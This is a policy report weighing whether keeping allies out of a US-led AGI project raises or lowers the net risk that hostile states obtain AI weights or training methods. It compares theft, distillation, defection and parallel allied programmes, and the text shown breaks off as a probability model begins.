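# Whether Excluding Allies from an AGI Project Increases Total Proliferation Risk

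## AGI projects, allies and the ways AI capabilities spread

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. If the United States starts a national project to build AGI, it will have to decide how much of the work, decision-making and secrets to share with its allies. That choice affects proliferation, meaning the spread of dangerous AI capability to more actors by theft, transfer, publication or independent development.

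If Washington closed its project to Britain, Japan and Germany, a Chinese intelligence service would have fewer officials to recruit and fewer foreign data centres to break into. But Britain and Japan might respond by starting a joint frontier programme, and Germany might spy on the American one. China could then steal from the joint programme, or from any German server that held what the spies had taken. Depending on how the allies react, the number of places from which a hostile state could get the technology might fall, stay about the same or rise. The risk also depends on how secure each site is and what it holds, since one careless site can leak more than four careful ones, and a British-Japanese programme that lags years behind has less worth stealing. Nobody has measured the net effect.

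In this report, the core project is the US-led effort to build AGI, whether or not it includes allies. A parallel programme is a separate frontier effort run by one or more allies outside the core project. Net leakage is the chance that dangerous capability reaches a hostile actor from any source, including the core project and all parallel programmes. A country can reduce leakage from its own project and still raise net leakage if its policy leads to leakier programmes elsewhere.

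The attack surface is all the people, sites, systems and suppliers through which someone could take a secret. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western efforts into one, part of the attack surface grows with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems, and part grows with total size, because people and buildings add up however they are divided among projects. A large enough single project can therefore have a larger attack surface than several small ones. The note does not discuss admitting allies, but the same reasoning applies. Admitting Japan adds Japanese staff and sites to one project, while excluding it adds staff, sites and a second set of security systems if Japan then builds its own. Those systems, however, protect only what Japan has managed to build or take.

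### What a core project could be

The best-known call for a government programme is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, and its 12 members approved the report unanimously. They asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Their definition of AGI is stricter than most, requiring systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They proposed multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, a defence priority mark that would give the project first claim on AI supplies. Despite the Manhattan Project comparison, this is closer to a partnership between government and industry than to a government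 laboratory. The recommendation neither includes nor excludes allies.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a fully governmental version, a single project under direct federal control. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce materials and compel companies to take defence contracts, might allow a de facto ban on large training runs elsewhere, because the project would hold the computing power. She adds that it is contested whether this is feasible. At the other end, private laboratories build the models, and the government decides who may use them and what their makers must report.

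Gatekeeping is the closest thing to a core project today. As of December 2026 there is no public sign of a single US government project to build AGI, though a classified one might leave few traces. The Genesis Mission, which can look like such a project, is meant to apply AI to science. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes it as an Energy Department effort, with over $5 billion committed, to speed up research across 278 projects.

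The Super Intelligence Force, another body whose name suggests an AGI project, is a task force that coordinates policy. President Trump announced it in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to report on AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which also mentions a charter under which it would examine whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. In December it was still working on the oversight of private companies. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) describes a meeting with company representatives about outside auditors and an independent committee, which the companies want to convene by January 31, 2027. The June 2026 directive that cut off foreign access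 to two American models is a stricter form of control.

What it would take to exclude allies depends on the form of the project. A government programme can keep foreigners out from the start by classifying the work. Private laboratories already have foreign staff, customers and offices (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London), so Washington would have to take away access that Britain already has. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and at least on this point, the wartime bomb programme is a poor analogy for today's private laboratories.

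### What can spread, and by which routes

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the most compact target for theft, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by an American research organisation, explains that weights matter so much because they combine the results of the computing power, data and methods used in training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and can use it without restrictions or monitoring. The defender's one advantage is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a security team can watch for unusual transfers of that much data.

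Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train a model well. An engineer can carry them out of the building in his head, without having to copy large files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a group whose methods are two years out of date needs around eight times the computing power for the same result. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, but stolen methods help with every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. Algorithmic secrets are therefore especially relevant to allies, because a middle power (a state such as Britain, Japan or Germany, technically able but far behind the United States and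 China in frontier AI) could use them to build its own programme, while a criminal gang probably could not.

AI capabilities also spread, more slowly, through access to a running model. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's outputs and trains another model on them, which doesn't require stealing the strong model's files. In September 2026, American security agencies warned that China-based companies were doing this to US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

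Theft gets the most attention of these routes, and it includes more than hacking. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. The same researchers note that an insight is generally easier to steal when more employees must know it. The basic worry about including partners is similar, since they add to the number of people who know.

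Deliberate transfer is any transfer the holder intends, from sharing secrets with London under a treaty to selling the technology outright. Onward transfer occurs when the recipient passes the technology to a third party, by choice or through a leak. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists threats that democracies could use to win a place in an American project. One is to build up their own capabilities and threaten to sell model weights to China. The author concedes that many of the demands on the list might seem unlikely at present.

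Once a developer has released a model's weights to the public, there is no benefit in protecting a particular copy, as RAND observes. Weights can also become public by accident. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

The remaining route is independent development, in which another group reaches the same capability through its own work. Secrecy can delay this by weeks or years, depending on the method, but cannot prevent it. A parallel programme in an allied country would most likely combine its own research with some published methods and perhaps some stolen ones.

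### How well the laboratories guard their secrets

RAND's study also introduced the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that most writers now use to judge how well weights are protected. SL1 keeps out amateurs. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-level cyber services, and SL5 should stop most of those services' top-priority operations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from about May 2026, gives the newest published estimate and puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk on the FAR.AI site, the speaker gives a personal estimate that most of them are finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

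Neither figure comes from an audit, but both indicate that current defences cannot reliably stop a determined state. The standard for SL5 is still being drafted, and its first revision, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in May 2026. The companies have continued to strengthen their defences since then. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they were recruiting from the intelligence services.

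The risk added by an allied partner depends on how secure the core project is. If the project stays near SL3, a foreign intelligence service may be able to steal from it directly, and a partner adds one more route to the several that already exist. Near SL5, the same partner could be the weakest point. These levels cover only model weights. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale whose top two levels call for isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. An allied government that wanted to share those secrets would have to impose the same requirements on its own people.

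### Degrees of exclusion

"Excluding allies" can mean at least four things, and a government can do any of them without the others.

| Excluded from | What the ally goes without | What admission would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Votes on training, release and military use | Plans and timetables, but not necessarily weights or methods |
| Use of the model | The running system, over the internet or on local servers | Outputs, which a rival could distil; also weights, if they sit on local servers |
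| Technical secrets | Weights and training methods | The secrets themselves |
| Chips | Processors for training and running large models | Hardware that could feed a parallel programme or go to a third country |

Current arrangements are mixed. Since a July 2025 order, American policy has been to export the full technology stack, "from chips to models to standards", to allies and partners, according to the government site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Some consortium proposals would give outside countries restricted use of the model but none of its technical secrets.

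The items in the table that create a risk of leaks may not be the ones that give allies a motive to build a rival. A hostile state would mostly want the technical secrets. An ally might start its own programme because it has lost access to a system its economy depends on, or because it has no say over one that could threaten it. If so, Washington could address the grievance without sharing the secrets, but not if allies want the ability to build such systems themselves. Unlike withholding the other items, denying chips makes a parallel programme harder to build as well as giving allies a reason to want one. It also invites retaliation. Forethought counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to the semiconductor supply chain, and they could threaten to withhold the equipment that American chips depend on.

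### Two meanings of proliferation

Much of the disagreement about allies comes from using "proliferation" to mean both an ally acquiring the capability and a hostile state acquiring it through an ally. Sharing weights with Britain is by definition proliferation in the first sense, however well Britain guards them. It counts in the second sense only to the extent that it makes China or Russia more likely to get a copy. Net leakage covers only proliferation in the second sense.

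An ally with AGI could misuse it, lose control of it or change its own geopolitical alignment after an election. Anyone who thinks these dangers are large will want few states to have AGI, whether or not they are allies. But this concern applies as much to a parallel Japanese programme as to a Japanese share in the American project.

The second meaning needs to be divided further by who the hostile actor is. Forethought separates theft by actors in general from theft by China because better security shuts out weaker thieves first, while China has both the means and a stronger motive to keep trying. A policy on allies could therefore reduce the chance that a criminal group or a small state obtains a dangerous model without much changing the chance that China does.

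## The case that shutting allies out spreads the technology

Opponents of exclusion argue that closing the American project to allies would shift the proliferation risk to the allies' own programmes, where Washington would have little say over security. The strongest version of the argument has six steps.

1. AGI will largely decide how much economic and military power each state has.
2. An ally with no share in the American project expects to depend on Washington for that power, or to be helpless against it.
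3. To avoid this, the ally builds a frontier system, buys what it needs to build one, or steals from the American project.
4. Each parallel programme gives hostile states more staff, sites and suppliers to attack.
5. A programme that starts behind is in a hurry, so it spends less on security.
6. If Washington had admitted the ally to a common project with common security rules, the ally would have had no motive to build or steal, and the extra targets would not exist.

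The conclusion that exclusion spreads the technology depends on every step of the argument. If Canada resents its exclusion but can neither build its own system nor steal the project's, China has nothing new to take and net leakage does not rise. If Japan starts a programme that it would have started anyway, exclusion did not cause any leaks from it. The argument also depends on the excluded ally rushing its programme, because admitting an ally carries its own risk, and a slow, well-guarded Japanese programme might leak less than Japanese staff inside the core project.

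Few authors make the whole argument. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest. He proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and warns that other states might respond to a purely national project by racing, "which could lead to shortcuts on security or safety". Yet he ranks a national project as the best at preventing theft, followed by an allied one and then a private one. He ranks the allied project best at avoiding harmful races and the national one worst. He does not estimate the total leaks from a national project and the programmes it might provoke.

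William MacAskill, who wrote the list of allied threats that Forethought published in January 2026, makes a similar concession. He tentatively favours an international project, but sees a drawback in that involving more actors could make secrets harder to protect. Both men want to include allies mainly for other reasons, such as sharing costs and limiting any one government's power. The security argument for inclusion therefore mostly combines points that different authors made for different purposes, and none of them tested it.

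### Why an ally would fear exclusion

The claim that AGI will decide power between states is a forecast. Much of the writing about it concerns rivals, but allies are more likely to worry about dependence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, warns that AI could make states unsure of the balance of power and afraid that rivals will overtake them. It notes that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth as a cause of war.

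Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the clearest account of that worry in *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the June 2026 cutoff of foreign access. He assumes that no ally can rely on American frontier AI and that whoever owns the best systems gains a decisive economic and military advantage. If both are true, a state without its own frontier systems is "at the mercy of those who build, own, and control them", and any reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own, however high the cost.

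Leicht thinks nobody disputes this logic, only its assumptions, which he also doubts. Models a few months behind the frontier might be good enough, the United States might be reliable enough for bilateral deals to work, or today's technical approach might fail and let others catch up. But he thinks the evidence keeps building for the worst case, in which the frontier matters a great deal and American policy is volatile.

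In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he explained why a lead of a few months could matter. A country that gets research results early can patent them, build better products, feed the data from those products back into its AI systems and start the next round ahead. He conceded that the effects would not be catastrophic in the near term and that faster growth usually helps everyone in an open market, but he is concerned about relative power. In a summary of the interview, Reed, the interviewer, gives the example of a dominant power that wants a weaker country's land, or a military base there.

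How much an ally fears exclusion also depends on whether its leaders believe AGI is close, and in 2025 many apparently did not. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips, partially excluding those in the lower tiers. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, the rule put western Europe in the first tier and much of eastern Europe in the second. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* found that the rule drew no meaningful public reaction, even though it endangered any joint European project that spanned both tiers. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule.

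The June 2026 directive had a stronger effect. Leicht describes fear, disorientation and alienation among allies. One likely reason is that it took away something people were already using, while the chip rule mostly limited future purchases. This is some evidence that exclusion frightens allies, but it is a single episode, and the chip rule is evidence against it.

### Building, buying and stealing

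MacAskill's list covers much more than new programmes. The effects in the right-hand column below are inferences, not part of his list.

| What allies could threaten | Likely effect on the spread of AGI |
|---|---|
| Start their own programme, an "Airbus for AGI" | Adds a target |
| Cut corners and race faster | Makes that target easier to rob |
| Sell model weights to China | Gives China the capability without a theft |
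| Supply chips or chip-making equipment to China | Helps China build its own system |
| Withhold chips or chip-making equipment from the United States | Slows the core project, but creates no new copy to steal |
| Ban their citizens from working on American projects | Sends home researchers who know American methods |
| Close their markets to American AI | Little direct effect |
| Attack data centres, or go to war | Mostly destruction, though a cyberattack could also take secrets |
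| Buy up chips and reserve them for an international project | None until someone trains a model on them |

In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same text, MacAskill explains that France, Germany, Spain and Britain set up Airbus partly because they did not want an American monopoly in jet airliners, and that it now has most of the market. This is evidence that allies will sometimes spend heavily to avoid depending on an American supplier. It has no bearing on leaks, since an adversary can buy an airliner on the open market. Britain's decision to build its own atomic bomb after the United States had shut it out is closer to the AGI case.

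One problem with the threat to build is that allies might not have a strong motive until it is too late. MacAskill thinks allies could build up their own capabilities if AGI is still a long way off. He expects the fear of "total disempowerment" to push governments towards extreme measures, but that fear sets in when they know AGI is near. Leicht similarly expects political awareness to lag behind the necessary decisions by at least a few months. For a government that panics late, stealing the technology would be quicker than building it, so the shorter the race, the more the argument depends on theft.

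MacAskill wants countries outside an international project to benefit from it, so that they have less reason to steal model weights, spy or race. His argument is about incentives, and he cites no case of an ally stealing weights.

Hiring researchers could spread secrets as effectively as theft, though it gets less attention. Leicht's plan for an allied programme involves paying very good engineers from existing laboratories a lot of money to join, and he mentions poaching American researchers. These recruits would bring unpublished training methods with them. The allied programme could then hold American secrets from its first month without spying, and Chinese intelligence could look for them in Europe as well as in California.

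Allies could also respond without starting a new frontier programme or resorting to theft. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, warns countries against building their own models at all costs and recommends a mix of less advanced domestic systems and import deals with several suppliers. Allies could instead organise a "third stack" of open-source models and varied hardware. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes this as a way for middle powers to avoid depending on either American or Chinese technology. An ally could also turn to China for AI infrastructure, which would be a serious loss for Washington but would not give Beijing a frontier model it lacked.

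Many allies may end up with one of these because they cannot do anything more ambitious. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he does not expect an allied AGI project to happen. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* says that no coalition of middle powers can match the superpowers' spending "dollar for dollar".

An open-source programme could spread dangerous capabilities even if it never reached the frontier. Reed asked Leicht why allies should not build one that stayed about four months behind the American laboratories and published its models. Leicht replied that every terrorist group and rogue state would then get each dangerous capability four months after the Americans did. Good security at the allied site would not help, because no one would need to steal the models. He added that some followers keep up by watching or distilling frontier models, which they can do only while those models are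 available. Cutting off access might therefore stop these followers while strengthening the motive to build an independent programme.

### Security in a programme that is catching up

Extra programmes almost by definition mean extra targets, and only the size of the effect is in doubt. Forethought's 2024 note on Western projects suggests that the US government could provide strong security to several projects, or require it of them. Washington can do either for companies in California, but it can only offer help to a programme in Paris or Tokyo, not impose rules on it. A government that started its programme to escape American control might refuse American security officers.

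A leak from one site could also make every other programme speed up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a scenario exercise called AI 2027, in which the leak of one model's weights to a foreign power sets off a rush to copy and scale the system. The scenario is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how often leaks occur.

The claim that hurried programmes neglect security rests mainly on incentives. In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid AGI development is already driving corner-cutting, which could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Forethought's 2024 note links racing to proliferation more directly, arguing that preventing proliferation takes time and investment, and that racing projects have less of both.

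Belfield writes that a laboratory at SL4 or SL5 might need windowless secure rooms and a ban on personal devices, on top of strict vetting and travel limits. He expects such measures to hurt recruitment, retention and the speed of research. These effects would be especially hard on a programme that is trying to catch up, because it is already short of skilled staff and time.

Racing could also make a government guard its technology more closely. A country that fears losing its lead has good reason to secure its model weights even while it skimps on safety tests, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* itself describes geopolitical competition leading to closer state involvement and tighter controls. Skimping on safety is therefore weak evidence that a country also skimps on security. A direct test would compare the security of leading and lagging laboratories, but none of these authors makes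 that comparison.

### Whether admission would remove the motive

A common project prevents extra targets only if its members give up their own programmes. If Britain joined the American project and kept a frontier laboratory at home, China could attack both. To avoid this, MacAskill would have members ban frontier training outside the project, while Belfield would bring in the remaining national and private projects at a late stage.

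Membership might not calm the fears that drive allies to build. In Belfield's version, Washington would probably make the decisions and consult its partners, who could object or withdraw. That might satisfy a government worried about losing access for a few weeks, but one convinced that it faces disempowerment, and ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to prevent it, might want much more than consultation. The argument depends on allies being afraid enough to build, and the more afraid they are, the more power Washington would have to share to reassure them.

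Washington would give up less by offering allies only access to finished models. Leicht suggests that South Korean firms, for example, could get restricted American models if they met shared standards on cybersecurity, general security and ties to China. But the Koreans would still depend on Washington to keep its word, and Leicht told 80,000 Hours that only a country with its own AGI can be certain of not losing out.

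A common project might also be a more tempting target. Forethought's 2024 note warns that a single Western project could provoke more serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. Combining projects would then leave attackers fewer ways in, but more attackers would try each one.

### Threats to build as a bargaining move

An ally that announces a frontier programme may mainly want a place in the American one. Belfield sketches a joint project without the United States, which could draw on Dutch and East Asian chip suppliers, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He cites reports that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, and this could form the project's nucleus. But he calls the idea "very much a second-best alternative", because allies would much rather join the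 American project, and because Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China. The idea is useful to allies because Washington might take it seriously enough to let them into its own project.

MacAskill thinks such threats might not need to be very credible if allies ask for little and the United States keeps control of most decisions. In a footnote, he adds that this was true when governments set up Intelsat, the international satellite organisation on which he models his project.

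If the threat works, the ally joins and never builds a parallel programme that could leak. An announcement of a sovereign AI plan is therefore poor evidence of a future leak. But to make the bluff believable, a government may have to buy chips and hire researchers, and a programme with a budget and staff can outlive the negotiation it was meant to win. If Washington admits every country that threatens to build, others will also have a reason to start.

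## The case that shutting allies out keeps secrets contained

Supporters of a closed project argue that each ally Washington admits gives spies another way to reach the project's secrets, while most allies it shuts out would never build anything worth stealing. If Japan joined, for example, some Japanese officials, engineers and data centres would gain access to secrets that only Americans had held. Chinese intelligence would need to get past only one of them and could choose the easiest. Washington could not vet Japanese staff, prosecute a Japanese leaker or inspect a Japanese laboratory as freely as it could at home. If Japan later left to build its own system, its engineers would take what they had learned with them. If Japan never joined, it would have no American secrets to lose, and any programme of its own would be so far behind that China would gain little by stealing from it.

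The points about staff, vetting and skills show only that admission adds some risk. To argue that exclusion reduces net leakage, its supporters must also show that if Japan were shut out, its own programme or spying would add less risk than admitting it would.

### A view held more in practice than in print

Published defences of shutting allies out of an AGI project are hard to find, and several security writers want the opposite. A Hoover Institution paper (2024), for example, calls for an agenda of "coalition intelligence and defense" in frontier AI. Parts of the case for exclusion appear mostly as concessions by people who want to share. MacAskill, in his note for Forethought, worries that more actors could make secrets harder to protect. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a treaty-based project open to many countries, concedes that inclusion "may pose a direct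 tradeoff with security". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the British and American AI safety institutes share some of their work with similar bodies abroad, but accepts that a leak becomes more likely as more actors hold the information. These concessions carry some weight because they count against the writers' own proposals, but none is backed by a measurement.

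American officials have acted on something like this view. In July 2026, Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks (Stanciuc, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, 2026). In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, until American officials had tested them. According to Stan (*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026), the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. A senior official also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies". Neither reason has much to do with British leaks, so the request only weakly supports the containment argument.

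It also didn't last. Washington had dropped the request by October 12 after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. In November, the United States signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology with Britain, Japan, South Korea and others. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes the State Department's announcement as saying that no nation "can secure the foundations of the SI era alone", using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). But the declaration is mainly about supply chains, and a government could sign it and still withhold its weights and training methods from the other signatories.

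### The weakest partner

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts insiders among the most significant risks to model weights and trade secrets, because a single compromised employee could steal years of research in minutes. It notes that RAND's study of model weights made reducing the number of people with access a priority. Each ally that joins raises that number and adds its own buildings, networks and laws, which will not all protect secrets equally well.

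An attacker with enough staff can probe every partner and then concentrate on the one that looks weakest. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the organisations that SL5 defences have to withstand can have more than 1,000 staff, including hackers, saboteurs and specialists in recruiting human sources.

A reader made a similar argument with invented numbers in a comment on Davidson and Hadshar's 2024 Forethought note about merging Western projects. In the example, an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single central project. If there are three projects, the attacker has to divide its effort and has a 33% chance against each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The reader was writing about AI companies, but the same calculation applies to three governments that each hold a full copy of the weights.

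The same calculation applies to three governments that Washington has shut out and that each build their own system. It favours exclusion only if those systems never exist or aren't worth stealing. It also assumes that the three break-ins are independent. If partners run the same software, they share the same flaws, and the true figure would be lower than 70%.

But a partner doesn't have to hold a full copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, because it reduces the number of devices that hold an insight and the number of people who know all of it. If a British team works only on tests for biological-weapons risk, a spy on that team gets the tests but not the training recipe. Belfield, who calls the security objection to allies legitimate and serious, would also keep the project's computing clusters in the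 United States and have American agencies run their physical, cyber and personnel security. Admitting allies would then add foreign staff but few foreign sites. MacAskill's plan would add many more sites abroad, since it puts half of the project's data centres in other member countries.

Compartments work less well when the boundary between harmless and dangerous knowledge is unclear. Thurnherr points out that testers often have to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities to measure them, and that a thief could use the same methods. Leaked test results could also show a rival which lines of research are worth trying. The British team might therefore hold something China wants even if it has never seen the weights. Thurnherr proposes sorting information by how much damage a leak would do. The institutes would freely share testing standards and definitions of AI incidents. They would keep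 weights, algorithmic secrets and access to unreleased models away from the wider network, though they might share some of this with particular trusted allies.

A closed project would also have foreign weak points, because it would depend on foreign suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a security-focused report, warns that companies make and package AI chips largely in Taiwan, that moving this work to the United States would take years, and that China could hide malicious components in the hardware. The report still concludes that a national project could go ahead, with difficult trade-offs. Suppliers rarely need to see a model's weights, so an ally that only makes chips poses a smaller risk of theft than an ally that works inside the laboratory. The larger danger from suppliers is sabotage and surveillance, which excluding allied governments does little to prevent.

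### How many projects, and how many governments

The 2024 note by Davidson and Hadshar is the closest thing to a published analysis of this trade-off, although it is about how many projects the West should have, not how many governments should take part. Merging projects would leave fewer security systems to attack. The merged project would also have more money for security than any of the original projects had, and probably access to the best protection the government can provide.

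But a merged project could also be larger than its predecessors combined. In a reply to a reader, the authors imagine three laboratories with 100 employees each. The government merges them and spends heavily to beat China, and the project grows to 1,000 staff instead of 300. Spies would then have more than three times as many people to try to recruit, though fewer separate networks to break into.

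The same reader asked why it would matter if a merger provoked attacks sooner, since early models are weaker and less useful to a thief. Forethought replied that it wasn't confident strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous. It reaches no firm verdict on theft, because a single project's weights would be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves, and it cannot tell how these effects balance.

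The reasoning about size also applies to allies, since adding 200 Canadian engineers would give China 200 more people to approach. The reasoning about resources partly applies, because Canadian money could help pay for better security.

Other parts of the note don't apply as well to allies. Merging two American laboratories leaves one fewer set of security systems, but admitting Canada doesn't, because Canada has no laboratory near the frontier to close. Canadian membership reduces leaks only if Canada would otherwise have built or stolen something.

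The paper leans against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power, but it also suggests that Washington could secure several projects. In a reply to a reader, one author guessed that the government could give two to five projects SL4 protection, and perhaps SL5. The guess was about companies under American law and did not cover laboratories under five different governments.

It is also unclear whether admitting allies would provoke heavier attacks, as merging projects might. Belfield expects the opposite. He thinks an adversary would fear a joint project less, because Washington would find it hard to secretly persuade several governments to launch a surprise attack. A less frightened adversary has less reason to use coercion, which he takes to include espionage. This seems plausible for attacks motivated by fear, but China would still want the technology for its own use.

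### Vetting and punishing across borders

Belfield describes how governments vet their own people for high-security work. Many government facilities employ only citizens, and some only people born in the country. They may reject anyone with close friends or family in a hostile state, because those ties could be used for blackmail. Investigators may ask about a candidate's finances, sexual preferences and drug habits. If an engineer in Munich worked on the project, Washington would have to trust German investigators to ask these questions and a German court to punish her if she leaked. Washington also could not search her laboratory without Germany's consent.

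Governments already have agreements for sharing classified information with allies. According to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), which proposes ways for AI safety institutes to exchange sensitive findings, these agreements require the recipient to protect a secret at least as well as the government that released it, store it securely, and show it only to people with a security clearance. NATO has a separate network for sharing classified information. Belfield adds that the United States shares highly sensitive intelligence with NATO and even more with its Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

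These arrangements show that allies can meet demanding standards for a long time, but not that the secrets are as safe as they would be with fewer holders. The best-known warning is Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. An ally's own agencies also do most of the enforcing, so if they were careless with an AGI project's secrets, Washington might not find out until after a leak.

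How much security Washington loses by relying on allies' vetting depends on how good its own vetting is. A classified government project could vet its staff very well, but vetting in private laboratories is weaker. *AI Security Priorities* says that American AI companies lack the vetting systems they would need to divide up sensitive work or receive classified warnings about threats, and suggests extending government clearances, or parts of the clearance process, to their researchers. It also cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Belfield notes that American companies may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. The objection that Washington cannot vet people abroad is therefore much stronger for a government AGI project than for the present arrangement, in which private companies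 build the models.

### Skills that a partner keeps

Washington can revoke a former partner's access, but the partner's engineers will still know how to train a model. Even within the United States, the law does little to stop such knowledge from spreading. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* explains that American trade-secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, and that confidentiality agreements can restrict specific information but do not stop researchers from taking their methods and judgement to their next job.

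An ally that joined for three years and then left could start its own programme with recent American methods, rather than the older ones it would have had if excluded. Its engineers might also pass the methods on, much as A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the European enrichment consortium Urenco to Pakistan.

A member may be able to use the project's secrets at home without leaving it. Another reader of Davidson and Hadshar, discussing a joint project between the United States and its rivals, doubted that members would put more effort into the shared project than into secret ones at home, and expected spies to report everything it learned to the national teams. Britain has much less reason than China or Russia to do this. But allies seek membership because they fear that Washington might one day cut them off, and that fear also gives them a reason to keep a small team at home and tell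 it what the project learns.

Compartments help here too, since engineers cannot take home information they were never given. A closed project has a similar problem with its own staff. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China. This suggests that a project would lose a lot of talent if it hired only people educated in America, though it is not evidence of disloyalty. If the project hired more widely, some of its staff would eventually go home with what they knew. Excluding the British government, for example, would not prevent this among British engineers who already work in California.

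MacAskill makes a related point in his case for an international project. As AGI gets closer, foreign researchers may become nervous about helping to build something that leaves the United States completely dominant. Including their governments could keep them on the project, while a closed project might lose them to labs abroad when their knowledge is most valuable.

### Whether excluded allies could build anything worth stealing

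In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar say they mostly use "western" to mean American, partly because they expect AGI too soon for any plausible developer to emerge outside the United States and China. If they are right, excluding allies cannot create a serious rival, and the main harm that opponents of exclusion warn about almost disappears. Allies' lack of chips and money also makes a serious rival unlikely. Davidson and Hadshar don't think their conclusions would change much if Western projects were spread over several countries, but they accept that a race across borders would be harder to regulate, which would make a single project more useful.

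An ally's programme that is far behind is less attractive to China, which is itself close to the frontier. But a criminal group or a small state could still gain a lot from a model two years out of date. A slow, badly guarded allied programme might therefore add almost nothing to the risk from China and a fair amount to the risk from everyone else. The claim also leaves out what allies can steal, since it covers only what they can build.

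The claim that allies are too far behind is also in tension with the worry that their engineers would take skills home. American training methods are of limited use to returning Japanese engineers if Japan lacks the chips and money to build a frontier model. If Japan lacks only those methods, it could catch up by hiring a few dozen researchers from American laboratories, and exclusion would give it a reason to do so. Both claims can be true if an ally mainly lacks know-how and can get it quickly only by joining the project. That might be the case for some allies for a few years, provided the United States could also stop its own researchers from taking jobs abroad.

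## A calculation that puts the two cases together

The cases for admitting and excluding allies differ mostly over how often partners would leak and how often the programmes of excluded allies would. A small probability model puts both on the same scale. Nobody has measured its inputs, so the numbers below are only illustrative. They show how far an input has to move before the answer changes.

### The two formulas

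Suppose that leaks are independent and that a hostile state gets the technology as soon as any one holder leaks it. Net leakage is then 1 minus the chance that every holder keeps the secret, as in the earlier example of three break-ins.

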